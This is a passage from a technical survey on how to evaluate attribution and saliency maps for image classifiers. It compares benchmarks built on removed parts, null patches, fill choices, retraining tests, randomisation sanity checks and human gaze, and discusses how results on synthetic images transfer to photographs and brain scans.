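LIME is the best method by AUC and KL divergence and the worst by SIM. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say its AUC is high because its superpixels separate the bird from the background. KernelSHAP also used superpixels, so both methods find the bird, but the low SIM suggests that they distribute the attribution wrongly among the bird's parts. KL divergence heavily penalises gaps, so it also favours methods that give every pixel in a patch the same score over methods that produce speckled maps.

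The researchers attribute the AUC values near 0.5 to a penalty for centred maps, but an AUC that takes its comparison pixels from random places in the image has no such penalty. Negative scores may better explain the values for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, the black background should score exactly zero, so every bird pixel with a negative score ranks below the background.

The differences in SIM are too small to rank the methods. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation across images was 0.430 around a mean of 0.380. SIM cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a spread that large is possible only if most images scored close to one of those limits, and the mean describes few of them. (The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP's SIM, 1.210, is impossible for such a score. It repeats the figure for KL divergence and is probably a misprint.)

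This network was also less adapted to the removal of parts than the networks in the original study were. Its frozen layers were trained on ImageNet photographs, so only the final layers could adapt to silhouettes, with or without missing parts.

### Patches that do not affect the output

*Do Explanations Explain?* works in the opposite direction. Instead of removing an existing part, the researchers constructed one whose removal has no effect. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in two patches while keeping the network's weights fixed. The first patch had to raise the score of class A. The second had to raise the score of another class, B, without changing the score of A. Writing S for the score of class A, they achieved this by minimising two penalties along with the main objective:

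[S(both patches) − S(first only)]² + [S(second only) − S(neither)]²

If both terms are zero, the second patch is a null feature for class A. Removing it changes nothing, whether or not the first patch is present. Optimisation only brings the terms close to zero, so a faithful map could still give the patch a little attribution.

The researchers made 1,000 such images and measured how much attribution the null patch received. In another test, each image had a single patch that raised the score of A but did not change the score of B. They measured the correlation across images between how strongly the map for A and the map for B marked this patch. Lower values are better in both columns.

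| Method | Attribution on the null patch | Same patch marked for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 |

IBA adds noise to activations inside the network and keeps the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights, FullGrad combines gradients from all layers, and DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network. The paper describes the first column as attribution on the null patch relative to the total, but a value of 1.03 looks more like a ratio between the two patches. If so, FullGrad and DeepSHAP marked the null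 patch about as strongly as the relevant one.

Extremal Perturbation has the best score in the first column, but only because the image also contained a relevant patch. When the only patch in the image had no effect on class B, the method still tended to mark it for B. Grad-CAM did well in both tests. The choice of layer also matters. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.453 at the last stage of a ResNet and 0.906 at the second.

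The plain gradient's 0.835 may not be an error, because removing a patch can leave the score unchanged even when the score is sensitive to small changes in the patch. For instance, suppose the score of class A depends on the patch's strength p as p(1 − p). The score is 0 both without the patch (p = 0) and with it (p = 1), but the derivative at p = 1 is −1, so weakening the patch slightly would raise the score. A null feature is therefore a fair test of methods that measure a contribution, but not of methods that measure local sensitivity.

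### Altered images unlike the training data

Testers usually cover part of a photograph because they cannot redraw it without a feature such as a bird's beak. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) measured how much the unfamiliar patch affects the results. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 squares and further trained a ResNet-50 on images, half of which had one square blanked out. The square was chosen at random, so its position could not reveal the class.

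Before this training, blanking the most damaging square of each photograph reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 41.9%. Afterwards it reduced accuracy from 76.9% to 54.0%, a drop about a third smaller. The network's initial unfamiliarity with blanked images probably explains much of the difference, though the extra training may also have taught it to use other parts of the image when one is missing.

The training also changed which attribution method ranked first. Grad-CAM's maps had the highest rank correlation with the measured importance of the squares without the training, at 0.342, compared with 0.261 for Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline. The training lowered Grad-CAM's correlation to 0.236, while Integrated Gradients changed little, to 0.255, and ranked first.

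Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that an unfamiliar fill can completely hide the differences between attribution methods. They used a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion, and removed patches in the order given by each map. They recorded the network's confidence after every 5% of patches and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which should be small if the map ranks the important patches first. In one version of the test, they painted the patches far darker than anything in the test scans. In another, they used attention masking, which stops the network from drawing any information from a patch and so needs no fill.

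| Order of removal | Black fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black fill, no method clearly beats a random order, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all four methods clearly beat a random order. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that their order hardly mattered. All the values for black fill are close to one third, which would be the average over the three classes if the output had stopped depending on the scan at all. Poolpol and colleagues tested only one network, which was right in 57% of cases, but low accuracy does not invalidate a measurement of what the network uses.

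The choice of fill affects rankings on ordinary photographs too. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combined five kinds of fill, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 removal tests. Across these tests, the same attribution methods were ranked in 17 different ways when the most influential patches were removed first, and in 23 when the least influential were. Subtracting the area under the most-influential-first curve from the area under the least-influential-first curve reduced the number of different rankings to seven. These differed only in the placement of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

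### Remove and retrain

Another remedy is the remove-and-retrain test, known as ROAR. The tester deletes from every image in the dataset the pixels that the maps rank highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, little useful information should remain, and accuracy should fall sharply.

In practice, removing the pixels an attribution method ranks highest often does not reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, removed 90% of the pixels from three small image datasets and retrained networks on the altered images. The retrained networks were more accurate after removal guided by the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients than after random removal, so by the logic of the test all three methods are worse than guessing.

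The paper gives two main reasons why this conclusion is wrong. First, the original network may have ignored some useful information. A faithful map ranks that information low, so it stays in the image after the removal, and the new network learns to use it. The map then scores poorly because it correctly described the original network.

The second reason is that evidence for a class can have negative attribution. Suppose that "kite" and "hawk" both have a score of 0, and that a wing pattern adds 0.5 to "kite" and 2 to "hawk". The pattern raises the score for "kite", but after softmax the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 18%, so the pattern's attribution for that probability is negative. Removing the highest attributions first leaves the pattern on the bird, where the new network can use it to recognise kites.

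Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, so that a good map leads to high accuracy. They adjust only the final layer of the original network, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. This is about 100 times faster than fully retraining a new network, and the result stays closer to the network that the map explains. They combine this test with a second one, which removes the pixels with the largest absolute attribution first, and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the score. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and the plain gradient scored 2.8.

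The researchers count it in the new test's favour that Integrated Gradients came first on the small datasets, as its theory would predict. That argument validates the test by assuming that the method is good. With a Swin transformer on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3 against SmoothGrad's 14.4, and either the method or the test could be responsible. The researchers blame the method, and say one possible cause is that it can assign zero attribution to two inputs that cancel each other, as it did in the handcrafted network.

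### The charge of circularity

One objection to measuring ground truth by removing parts of the image is that perturbation methods do the same thing. Occlusion that covers exactly one part at a time, with the same fill as the ground truth measurement, passes by construction, as it would in the contrast test.

Even a partial match between an attribution method and the removal procedure can raise the method's score considerably. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of removing single connections, rather than pixels, from a model of the fly's visual system by replacing each connection's signal with its average value. A gradient-based estimate had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the measured effects when it used zero as its reference, and 0.872 when it used the average. This gain is far larger than the usual difference between attribution methods, and the estimate that improved was not a perturbation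 method.

Blücher and colleagues tested this criticism on images. On a scale where random maps score 0, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same fill as the test. The best method that removes nothing, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. With the worst of the other fills, the Shapley values scored 0.40, so matching the fill accounted for 0.07 of their 0.12 lead. The remaining 0.05 may also be partly unfair, because the Shapley values and the test removed the same superpixels.

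A very small removal favours gradient methods instead, as in the test by Nielsen and colleagues. In the experiment on tabular data by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, each input took values spaced 0.01 apart, and "removing" an input meant lowering it by 0.01. As expected, the plain gradient reached a SIM of 0.98, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and LIME 0.56.

Perturbation methods do not always score best when their procedure only loosely matches the one used to produce the ground truth. LIME had the lowest SIM on the black-and-white birds, although it used the same black fill as the ground truth. In the ImageNet test with the extra training, RISE scored 0.131, about half the score of Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline.

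Any test of faithfulness has to change the image, but the only requirement is that the change be independent of the map under test. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) makes this point about networks that use ultrasound clips to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out. Removing a region that doctors have outlined gives an independent reference, whereas deletion curves use the map to decide what to remove.

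### Two redundant parts

Independence does not help if single removals give a misleading answer. Suppose a network recognises a species by its beak or its tail, and either is enough. The output is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The feet have no effect. For a complete bird, different methods give:

| Method | Beak | Tail | Feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one part at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
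| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| RISE, each part visible half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Smallest region that preserves the output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row could equally mark the tail instead of the beak. The beak and tail matter no more than the feet when importance is measured by removing one part at a time. Occlusion agrees perfectly with this ground truth, while Shapley values are scored as wrong because they divide the credit between the two parts that the network uses. The objection that the test is circular is correct here, because the test and the occlusion map both miss the network's use of the beak and tail.

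FunnyBirds has a lot of this redundancy. Only 50 of 2,592 possible combinations are in use, so a bird without its tail has only about a one in seven chance of matching a second species, and the chance is lower for the other parts. Training therefore usually teaches the network to name the same species after a single part is removed. Hesse and colleagues measure the raw class score, which can still fall, but the size of the fall may not show how much the network relied on the part. They state that single removals treat the network as if it processed each part separately.

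A tester can solve this by removing parts in combination. Removing the beak and tail together lowers the output from 1 to 0, which reveals the redundancy. Five parts have only 32 combinations, and the FunnyBirds training includes birds with any number of parts missing, so the tester could run all 32 without producing an unfamiliar image. The results would give exact Shapley values as well as the effects of single removals, so the tester could score each attribution method against the quantity it is meant to estimate.

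Real images usually have too many combinations of parts to test, so the tester has to decide which parts belong together. In the heart study, this decision changed the conclusion about whether the network used the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Doctors had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each clip, and removing it from those frames left it visible in the others. Removing it from the whole clip led to the opposite conclusion.

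## Whether the different checks agree

An attribution method that does well on one kind of check often does badly on another. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found no agreed best method even among sixteen benchmarks that all had a built-in correct answer. Gaze adds a further source of disagreement, because a map can match where people look, what the classifier uses, both or neither:

| | Matches the model | Does not match the model |
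|---|---|---|
| **Matches gaze** | A map that marks a handwritten digit on an empty background, for a network that reads digits | The outline of a bird, drawn by an edge detector without any classifier |
| **Does not match gaze** | A map that marks the white square in the corner of an automobile photograph, for Birchfield's network that relied on such squares | A map with the same value at every pixel except two |

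Nobody recorded gaze for these four examples, but we can easily guess where people would look. A gaze score cannot distinguish the two maps in the first row. That would hardly matter if nearly all real maps matched both human gaze and the classifier's sensitivities, or neither. Researchers could then use gaze as an easier substitute for experiments on the classifier.

### Random networks and edge detectors

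An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looked strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods, so they tested whether those maps depended on the classifier at all.

Their first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, working from the output down to the first layer, and compares the new map with the original at each step. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

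The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of one photograph, the shape of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones. However, the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

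So the result for these two methods depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attribution values. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that the original tests used unsigned maps, and argues that a method can fail the tests for reasons other than insensitivity to the network. The first objection is only partly right, because Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations for both signed and unsigned maps.

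Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline, so the bird stays visible in their maps even if the gradient is pure noise.

Edges can appear without any such multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network of one layer, which slides a small filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, meaning those whose response is not negative. For example, take a filter with the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2 and slide it along a row of pixels that continues evenly on both sides:

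```
brightness        0.1   0.1   0.1   0.5   0.5   0.5
filter response   0.1   0.1   0.9  -0.3   0.5   0.5
gradient            1     1    -1     4    -1     1
```

In the even areas all units are active, and the gradient is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. At the edge one unit switches off, which changes the gradient of the three pixels connected to it. The edge stands out even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

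Edges also attract human eyes, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. An edge is a local contrast in brightness or colour, which is what the classic models that predict gaze compute. Edges also form the outlines of objects and the details that distinguish them, whereas sky or a bare wall offers little to inspect. A map of edges therefore often overlaps with a fixation map. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that gradient-based maps are likely to look right to people whether or not they reflect the model. By the same reasoning, a gaze score could favour the methods that depend least on the classifier.

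### Did the test images confound the result?

An attribution method can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network even if it doesn't ignore the network. When an image contains only a digit, the random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the trained network has to use it. Faithful maps of both networks would then mark the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounded the earlier result. The task determined both what the trained network learned and what the test images contained. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they often show one object in the middle.

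They designed tasks in which a trained network has to concentrate on something that a random network would not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

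On the first task, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. On the other two tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the object that determined the label. With a random network, both methods marked the espresso and the baboon alike.

Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, not similarity scores. The examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on a network's weights, but not how much it does so in ordinary photographs, where the maps hardly changed. Measuring the random network's response to the bird, as in the test protocol, would show whether a map that marks the bird is also correct for that network.

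The green rectangle test by Szczepankiewicz and colleagues supports the reply. Guided backpropagation on the small network kept marking the original corner, whereas an edge detector would have marked the rectangle's new position.

That test also gives guided backpropagation a very different rank from the randomisation test:

| Check | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
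| Does the map change when the weights become random? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Score on the green rectangle, ResNet-50 (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Attribution on a patch without influence (lower is better) | 0.835 | 0.135 | 0.704 |

The last row comes from *Do Explanations Explain?*, which used different images. Guided backpropagation is worst on the first check, best on the second and in between on the third. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing a randomisation test is necessary but may be too weak a requirement to rank methods.

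### Testing the scores themselves

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses images with a ground truth to check several scores that do not need one.

The researchers placed circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. This gave six classes. Colour, angle, size and position were random, and some shapes were very small. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the class. The test images used backgrounds that the networks had not seen in training. Four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny) each classified about 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map.

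They made maps with ten methods: Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM, ShapleyCAM, Guided Grad-CAM, LIME, DeepLIFT, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. They measured each map's true quality by its cosine similarity to the correct map, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. Then they calculated how strongly the following scores correlated with that quality.

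| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Average Drop | Multiplies the image by the map and records the share of the output that is lost |
| Complexity | Averages the map's values, with lower being better |
| Coherency | Makes a new map of the multiplied image and correlates it with the first map |
| ADCC | Takes the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − Average Drop |
| ROAD | Removes the lowest-ranked pixels, then separately the highest-ranked ones, and subtracts the second output from the first |
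| ARCC | Replaces 1 − Average Drop in ADCC with ROAD |

ARCC, the team's own proposal, had the highest correlation with the ground truth, and Average Drop had the lowest. The team repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, whose overall score combines several tests based on removing parts. There ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop was last again.

Average Drop has an obvious flaw. If the output is 0.9 for the whole image and 0.6 after multiplication by the map, the drop is 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so its drop is zero, a perfect result. (The printed formula divides by the second output instead of the first. The drop could then exceed 1, which ADCC does not allow for, so this is probably a misprint.)

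ADCC was supposed to prevent this by penalising large maps. Domeniconi and colleagues defeated it with a map of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying by this map merely darkens the picture, and the networks still recognised the objects. Suppose the output drops by 10%. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. The score is then

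ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this map's score was similar to those of real attribution maps. Its ARCC was correctly low, because a map with no meaningful order of pixels has a ROAD score close to zero. For example, if ROAD is 0.01, ARCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 100), or about 0.03.

The ground truth in this study is good but not perfect. High accuracy on new backgrounds shows that the networks used the shapes, but not which pixels of the shapes they used. For example, an empty circle differs from a filled one only on the inside. If the ground truth covers only the outline, a map that marks the inside counts as wrong, even though the network may need the inside to tell the two circles apart. The many small shapes may also favor ARCC, which rewards compact maps. Its tie with ROAD on FunnyBirds, a dataset from another team, is consistent with that.

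ARCC also cannot replace a test of graded contrast, because Domeniconi and colleagues first rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, which removes any change in the overall scale of its values. ARCC does respond to a map's values, whereas ROAD uses only their order. Flattening one map by taking its eighth root lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63 and left ROAD at 0.71.

Even a better score does not rank methods consistently across classifiers. On ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest ARCC of the ten unmodified methods for VGG11 (0.54) and the lowest for Swin-Tiny (0.07).

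### Disagreement among model-based scores

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared scores with each other rather than with a ground truth. The study applied 14 attribution methods to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, from small grey digits to ImageNet photographs. Most of the scores remove or insert pixels in the order given by the map. Others compare the map's predictions with the effect of random changes to the image, or check whether the map marks a small patch designed to fool the classifier.

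Most pairs of scores had low correlations, which suggests that they measure different properties, even though nearly all are supposed to measure accuracy. The ranking of methods also varied with the dataset. For example, DeepSHAP, a slower extension of DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images by most scores, but lost to it on most images of handwritten digits by almost every score.

On larger images, the methods split into two groups that did well on different scores: Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP in one, and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines) in the other. The first group marks broad regions and the second marks individual pixels, and Gevaert and colleagues suspect that this explains the split. A score that removes whole regions may suit one group, while a score that removes single pixels may suit the other.

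Different fill values mattered less. Replacing the most important pixels with a constant fill and with a blurred one gave scores that correlated at 0.87 on ImageNet. This correlation is calculated across images for one method at a time and then averaged over methods, so it shows that a method tends to do well on the same images under both fills. The order of the methods can still change, which makes the result compatible with the finding of Blücher and colleagues that changes in fill, patch size and network produced many different rankings.

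Some of the disagreement may arise because the maps answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". A patch that raises the scores for both breeds equally belongs in a map for the first question but not in one for the second.

The team therefore proposed four new scores. Three are for contrasts between two classes, between a class and the rest of its group, and between two groups, and the fourth is for a group on its own. They tested ten methods on four networks, using a version of each method suited to the question. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers, came first on all four scores but third on CDROP, an older score for contrasts between classes.

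Elisha and colleagues take the third place as a sign that CDROP is faulty, partly because IIA's maps look focused. This is weak evidence, since a focused map can be wrong. Their results also give little support to the claim that different questions need different scores in practice. On ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, all four scores rank the methods in the same order for every network, except that two adjacent methods swap places once. The distinction between the questions is still sound and matters when a tester decides which output a map should explain.

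### Usefulness to people

One could also judge a map by whether it helps people make better decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 non-experts a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw an attribution map. Others saw either three similar training photographs or a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A third of the test images contained small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. The table gives the average accuracy of the participants' answers.

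| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. A map that did not depend on the classifier was about as useful as one that described it, so usefulness in this task is not evidence of faithfulness.

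Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predicted which maps would help. They used the pointing game and two measures of overlap with the box annotators had drawn around the object. The correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. The calculation covered only photographs the network had classified correctly, which may have reduced the correlations.

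### Scoring the same maps against gaze and the model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, came closest to comparing gaze directly with model responses. They had eye-tracking recordings for 144 ImageNet photographs from two tasks, naming the object and explaining why a given label was right. They compared these fixation maps with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for the classifiers ResNet-50 and Xception.

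They also tested the fixation maps as if they were attribution maps, by deleting or inserting the parts of the image people had looked at most and recording the classifier's confidence. The fixation maps were less faithful than the Grad-CAM maps. Fixation maps from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task, possibly because people look at only as much as they need to name an object but search for all the relevant evidence to explain a label.

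Next, the researchers adjusted the Grad-CAM formula to make its maps resemble gaze. They learned eight parameters that control how strongly positive and negative values count and how much the map is smoothed. The correlation with gaze from the explanation task rose above 0.7, but faithfulness, meaning how well the maps describe the model, fell slightly on three of the four measures. It rose only on the insertion test with Xception.

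The result was the opposite for object detectors, networks that locate every car or pedestrian in a scene. When people searched driving scenes for vehicles, their fixation maps were usually more faithful to the detectors than the attribution maps were. Adjusting the attribution maps to resemble gaze also improved most measures of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues infer that detectors and people may use similar information. Smoothing could also explain part of the gain, because the original maps were fragmented and a smooth map uncovers whole vehicles at once.

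Even for detectors, a map's match with gaze was a poor guide to its faithfulness on a particular image. On the insertion test, the correlation between the two was 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other. On the deletion test, both correlations were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The match with gaze therefore accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in faithfulness.

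A method can do well on both kinds of check. *FovEx* (2024) reports that its method, which is inspired by human vision, matched human gaze better than the other methods tested and also did well on several model-based scores. But one method's success does not show that the two kinds of check rank other methods similarly.

A map can also get a high gaze score while emphasising different features from the ones people look at. In the portraits that Stefani and colleagues used, people looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the maps for ResNet-50 emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The correlations with gaze were still between 0.68 and 0.71, perhaps because the gaze maps and the attribution maps both cover the middle of the face. Comparing the maps of two networks cannot replace the missing ground truth either, because their correlation does not show whether either map is faithful.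 The maps for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base correlated at 0.70 on the portraits but at only 0.22 on the X-rays.

A limited literature search found no study that scores the same maps against both human gaze and a known or planted model sensitivity. Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness by filling deleted areas with random colours and by inserting parts of the image into a black background, so their results may depend on those choices. For a cleaner comparison, a tester could run the test protocol on the SID4VAM displays, which come with gaze recordings, and score each map against both the classifier's response and the fixations. Displays where people find the target and the classifier misses it, or the reverse, would be the most informative, because a map cannot match both the fixations and the classifier's response.

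## How far results on synthetic images carry over to photographs

An attribution method whose maps track a classifier's response to bars and shapes in pop-out displays may still be unreliable on photographs. Some methods pass such a test by construction. The arithmetic that makes them pass also holds for photographs, but passing is no extra reason to trust them. For other methods, whether the result carries over depends on what changes between the display and the photograph.

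### What changes

A change of network is the biggest obstacle to applying results from synthetic images to photographs. An ImageNet classifier has no class for an odd bar, so the tester usually trains another network, or at least a new output, for the synthetic displays. Grad-CAM can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every image. Passing the test on one network is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method will pass on another, even with the same images.

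The layers that carry the relevant signal can also differ between synthetic images and photographs. In VGG-16, the signal from an odd item has nearly vanished by the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM usually uses to compute its map. Evidence for a dog or a car probably survives to that layer, because the classification depends on it. Grad-CAM could therefore miss bars in synthetic images and still work on photographs. This matters less for occlusion and RISE, which use only the network's outputs.

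Many features also vary at once in photographs. In a display series, only the target's contrast changes, so a complete method has to give that contrast all the credit. A red jacket on snow differs from its surroundings in colour, brightness, texture and shape. A map has only one score per pixel, so it cannot show which of these features produced the score. If the features interact, methods can also divide the credit differently without any calculation error.

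Object-level features cause a further problem for methods that, unlike the plain gradient, need a baseline or fill value. A bar has zero contrast when its brightness matches the background, but no set of pixel values is obviously "zero face". The user has to choose a replacement, which brings the usual problems of fill values.

### The same features on different backgrounds

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, tested the effect of the background by putting identical artificial lesions on Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy random pattern, and on slices from real brain MRI scans. They cut the noise to the outline of a brain so that both sets had the same shape. Images of class 1 had no lesion, and images of class 2 had two round ones, each 10 pixels wide. They trained a small convolutional network on 42,000 images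 of each kind. Average accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on MRI.

They then compared eight attribution methods on 200 images per background. The plain gradient did fairly well on both noise and MRI backgrounds, with sharper maps on MRI. LRP-z, the simplest version of layer-wise relevance propagation, did well on MRI but less well on noise. PatternNet, which estimates what the signal looks like from the training data, did better on noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The plain gradient and LRP-z sometimes marked lesions in images that had none, especially in MRI slices.

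The background clearly affected the maps, but the network and the lesion contrast changed with it. Budding and colleagues made maps for a separately trained network on each background, and the two networks may have learned different cues. The contrast changed because the lesions multiplied the brightness of the background instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A lesion that darkens its centre by 30% lowers a pixel of 0.8 by 0.24 but a pixel of 0.2 by only 0.06. The maps that highlighted non-existent lesions may even have been correct, if the network responded to dark spots in healthy tissue. Brightening those spots and running the network again would have shown whether it did.

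Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also varied how complicated the network's rule was. Their images were 64 by 64 pixels, with a white letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. In a simple task, the label depended on one object, such as the large box, while in a complex task it depended on several, for instance on whether both boxes were present. Tests on every combination of objects confirmed that each network had learned its rule. The researchers then measured the share of attribution on the objects that determined the label.

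In the simple tasks, most methods put, on average, more than half of the attribution on the right object. That share fell when irrelevant objects were visible, although the rule had not changed. In the complex tasks, even the better methods, such as Integrated Gradients, only just exceeded half. Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums and trained new networks on the same rules. Every method's worst result was now far below half, even in the simple tasks.

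The black background probably made Integrated Gradients and gradient times input look better than they are, because they normally give black areas a score of zero whatever the network does. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can give black areas other scores, and they were among the weak methods on the black background. As with the digits in BlockMNIST, marking empty areas may have been correct, because a box could appear anywhere. A stadium background has few black pixels, so Integrated Gradients and gradient times input largely lose their advantage there.

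Kim and colleagues suggest that a score on their synthetic images is roughly an optimistic upper bound for harder, real images. That fits their results, but it is not a general rule, because in the lesion study the plain gradient gave clearer maps on real scans than on synthetic noise.

### Controlled changes in brain scans

An experimenter can also alter one feature inside a real image. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, did this with the lateral ventricles, two fluid-filled spaces in the brain that grow with age. They trained a network to estimate people's age from 3,027 MRI scans. They then trained a second network of the same design after enlarging the ventricles in each scan in proportion to the person's age. A coefficient from 0 to 1 set the share of neighbouring white-matter voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) that took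 on the brightness of a ventricle.

The researchers used seven methods to make maps for 370 other people and compared the maps with the average difference between altered and unaltered scans. Their reference method was the plain gradient with everything outside the brain set to zero. The table compares the methods with this reference for the second network.

| Method | NSS | CC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
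| Integrated Gradients | +88% | +87% | +78% |
| Gradient times input | +49% | +56% | +40% |
| Gradient-based SHAP | −2% | −10% | about the same |

The unmasked gradient, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM typically scored more than 75% below the reference because they mostly marked the area outside the brain. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline cannot mark that area. This explains part of its lead over the unmasked gradient, but not its lead over the masked gradient.

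The altered area shows where the images were changed, but the network may have relied on it only partly. The second network's average error was 4.33 years, compared with 4.87 for the first, so the larger ventricles did not make the task easy. Thinning of the cortex and other signs of ageing were still present in the images, and a faithful map should mark any that the network used.

Guo and colleagues averaged the maps over people, but their design could also support a much stricter test, which would apply the test protocol to a real image. A tester could freeze the network, use the coefficient to enlarge the ventricles in a single scan in steps, record the estimated age at each step, and check whether the map's total over the altered voxels changes with the estimate.

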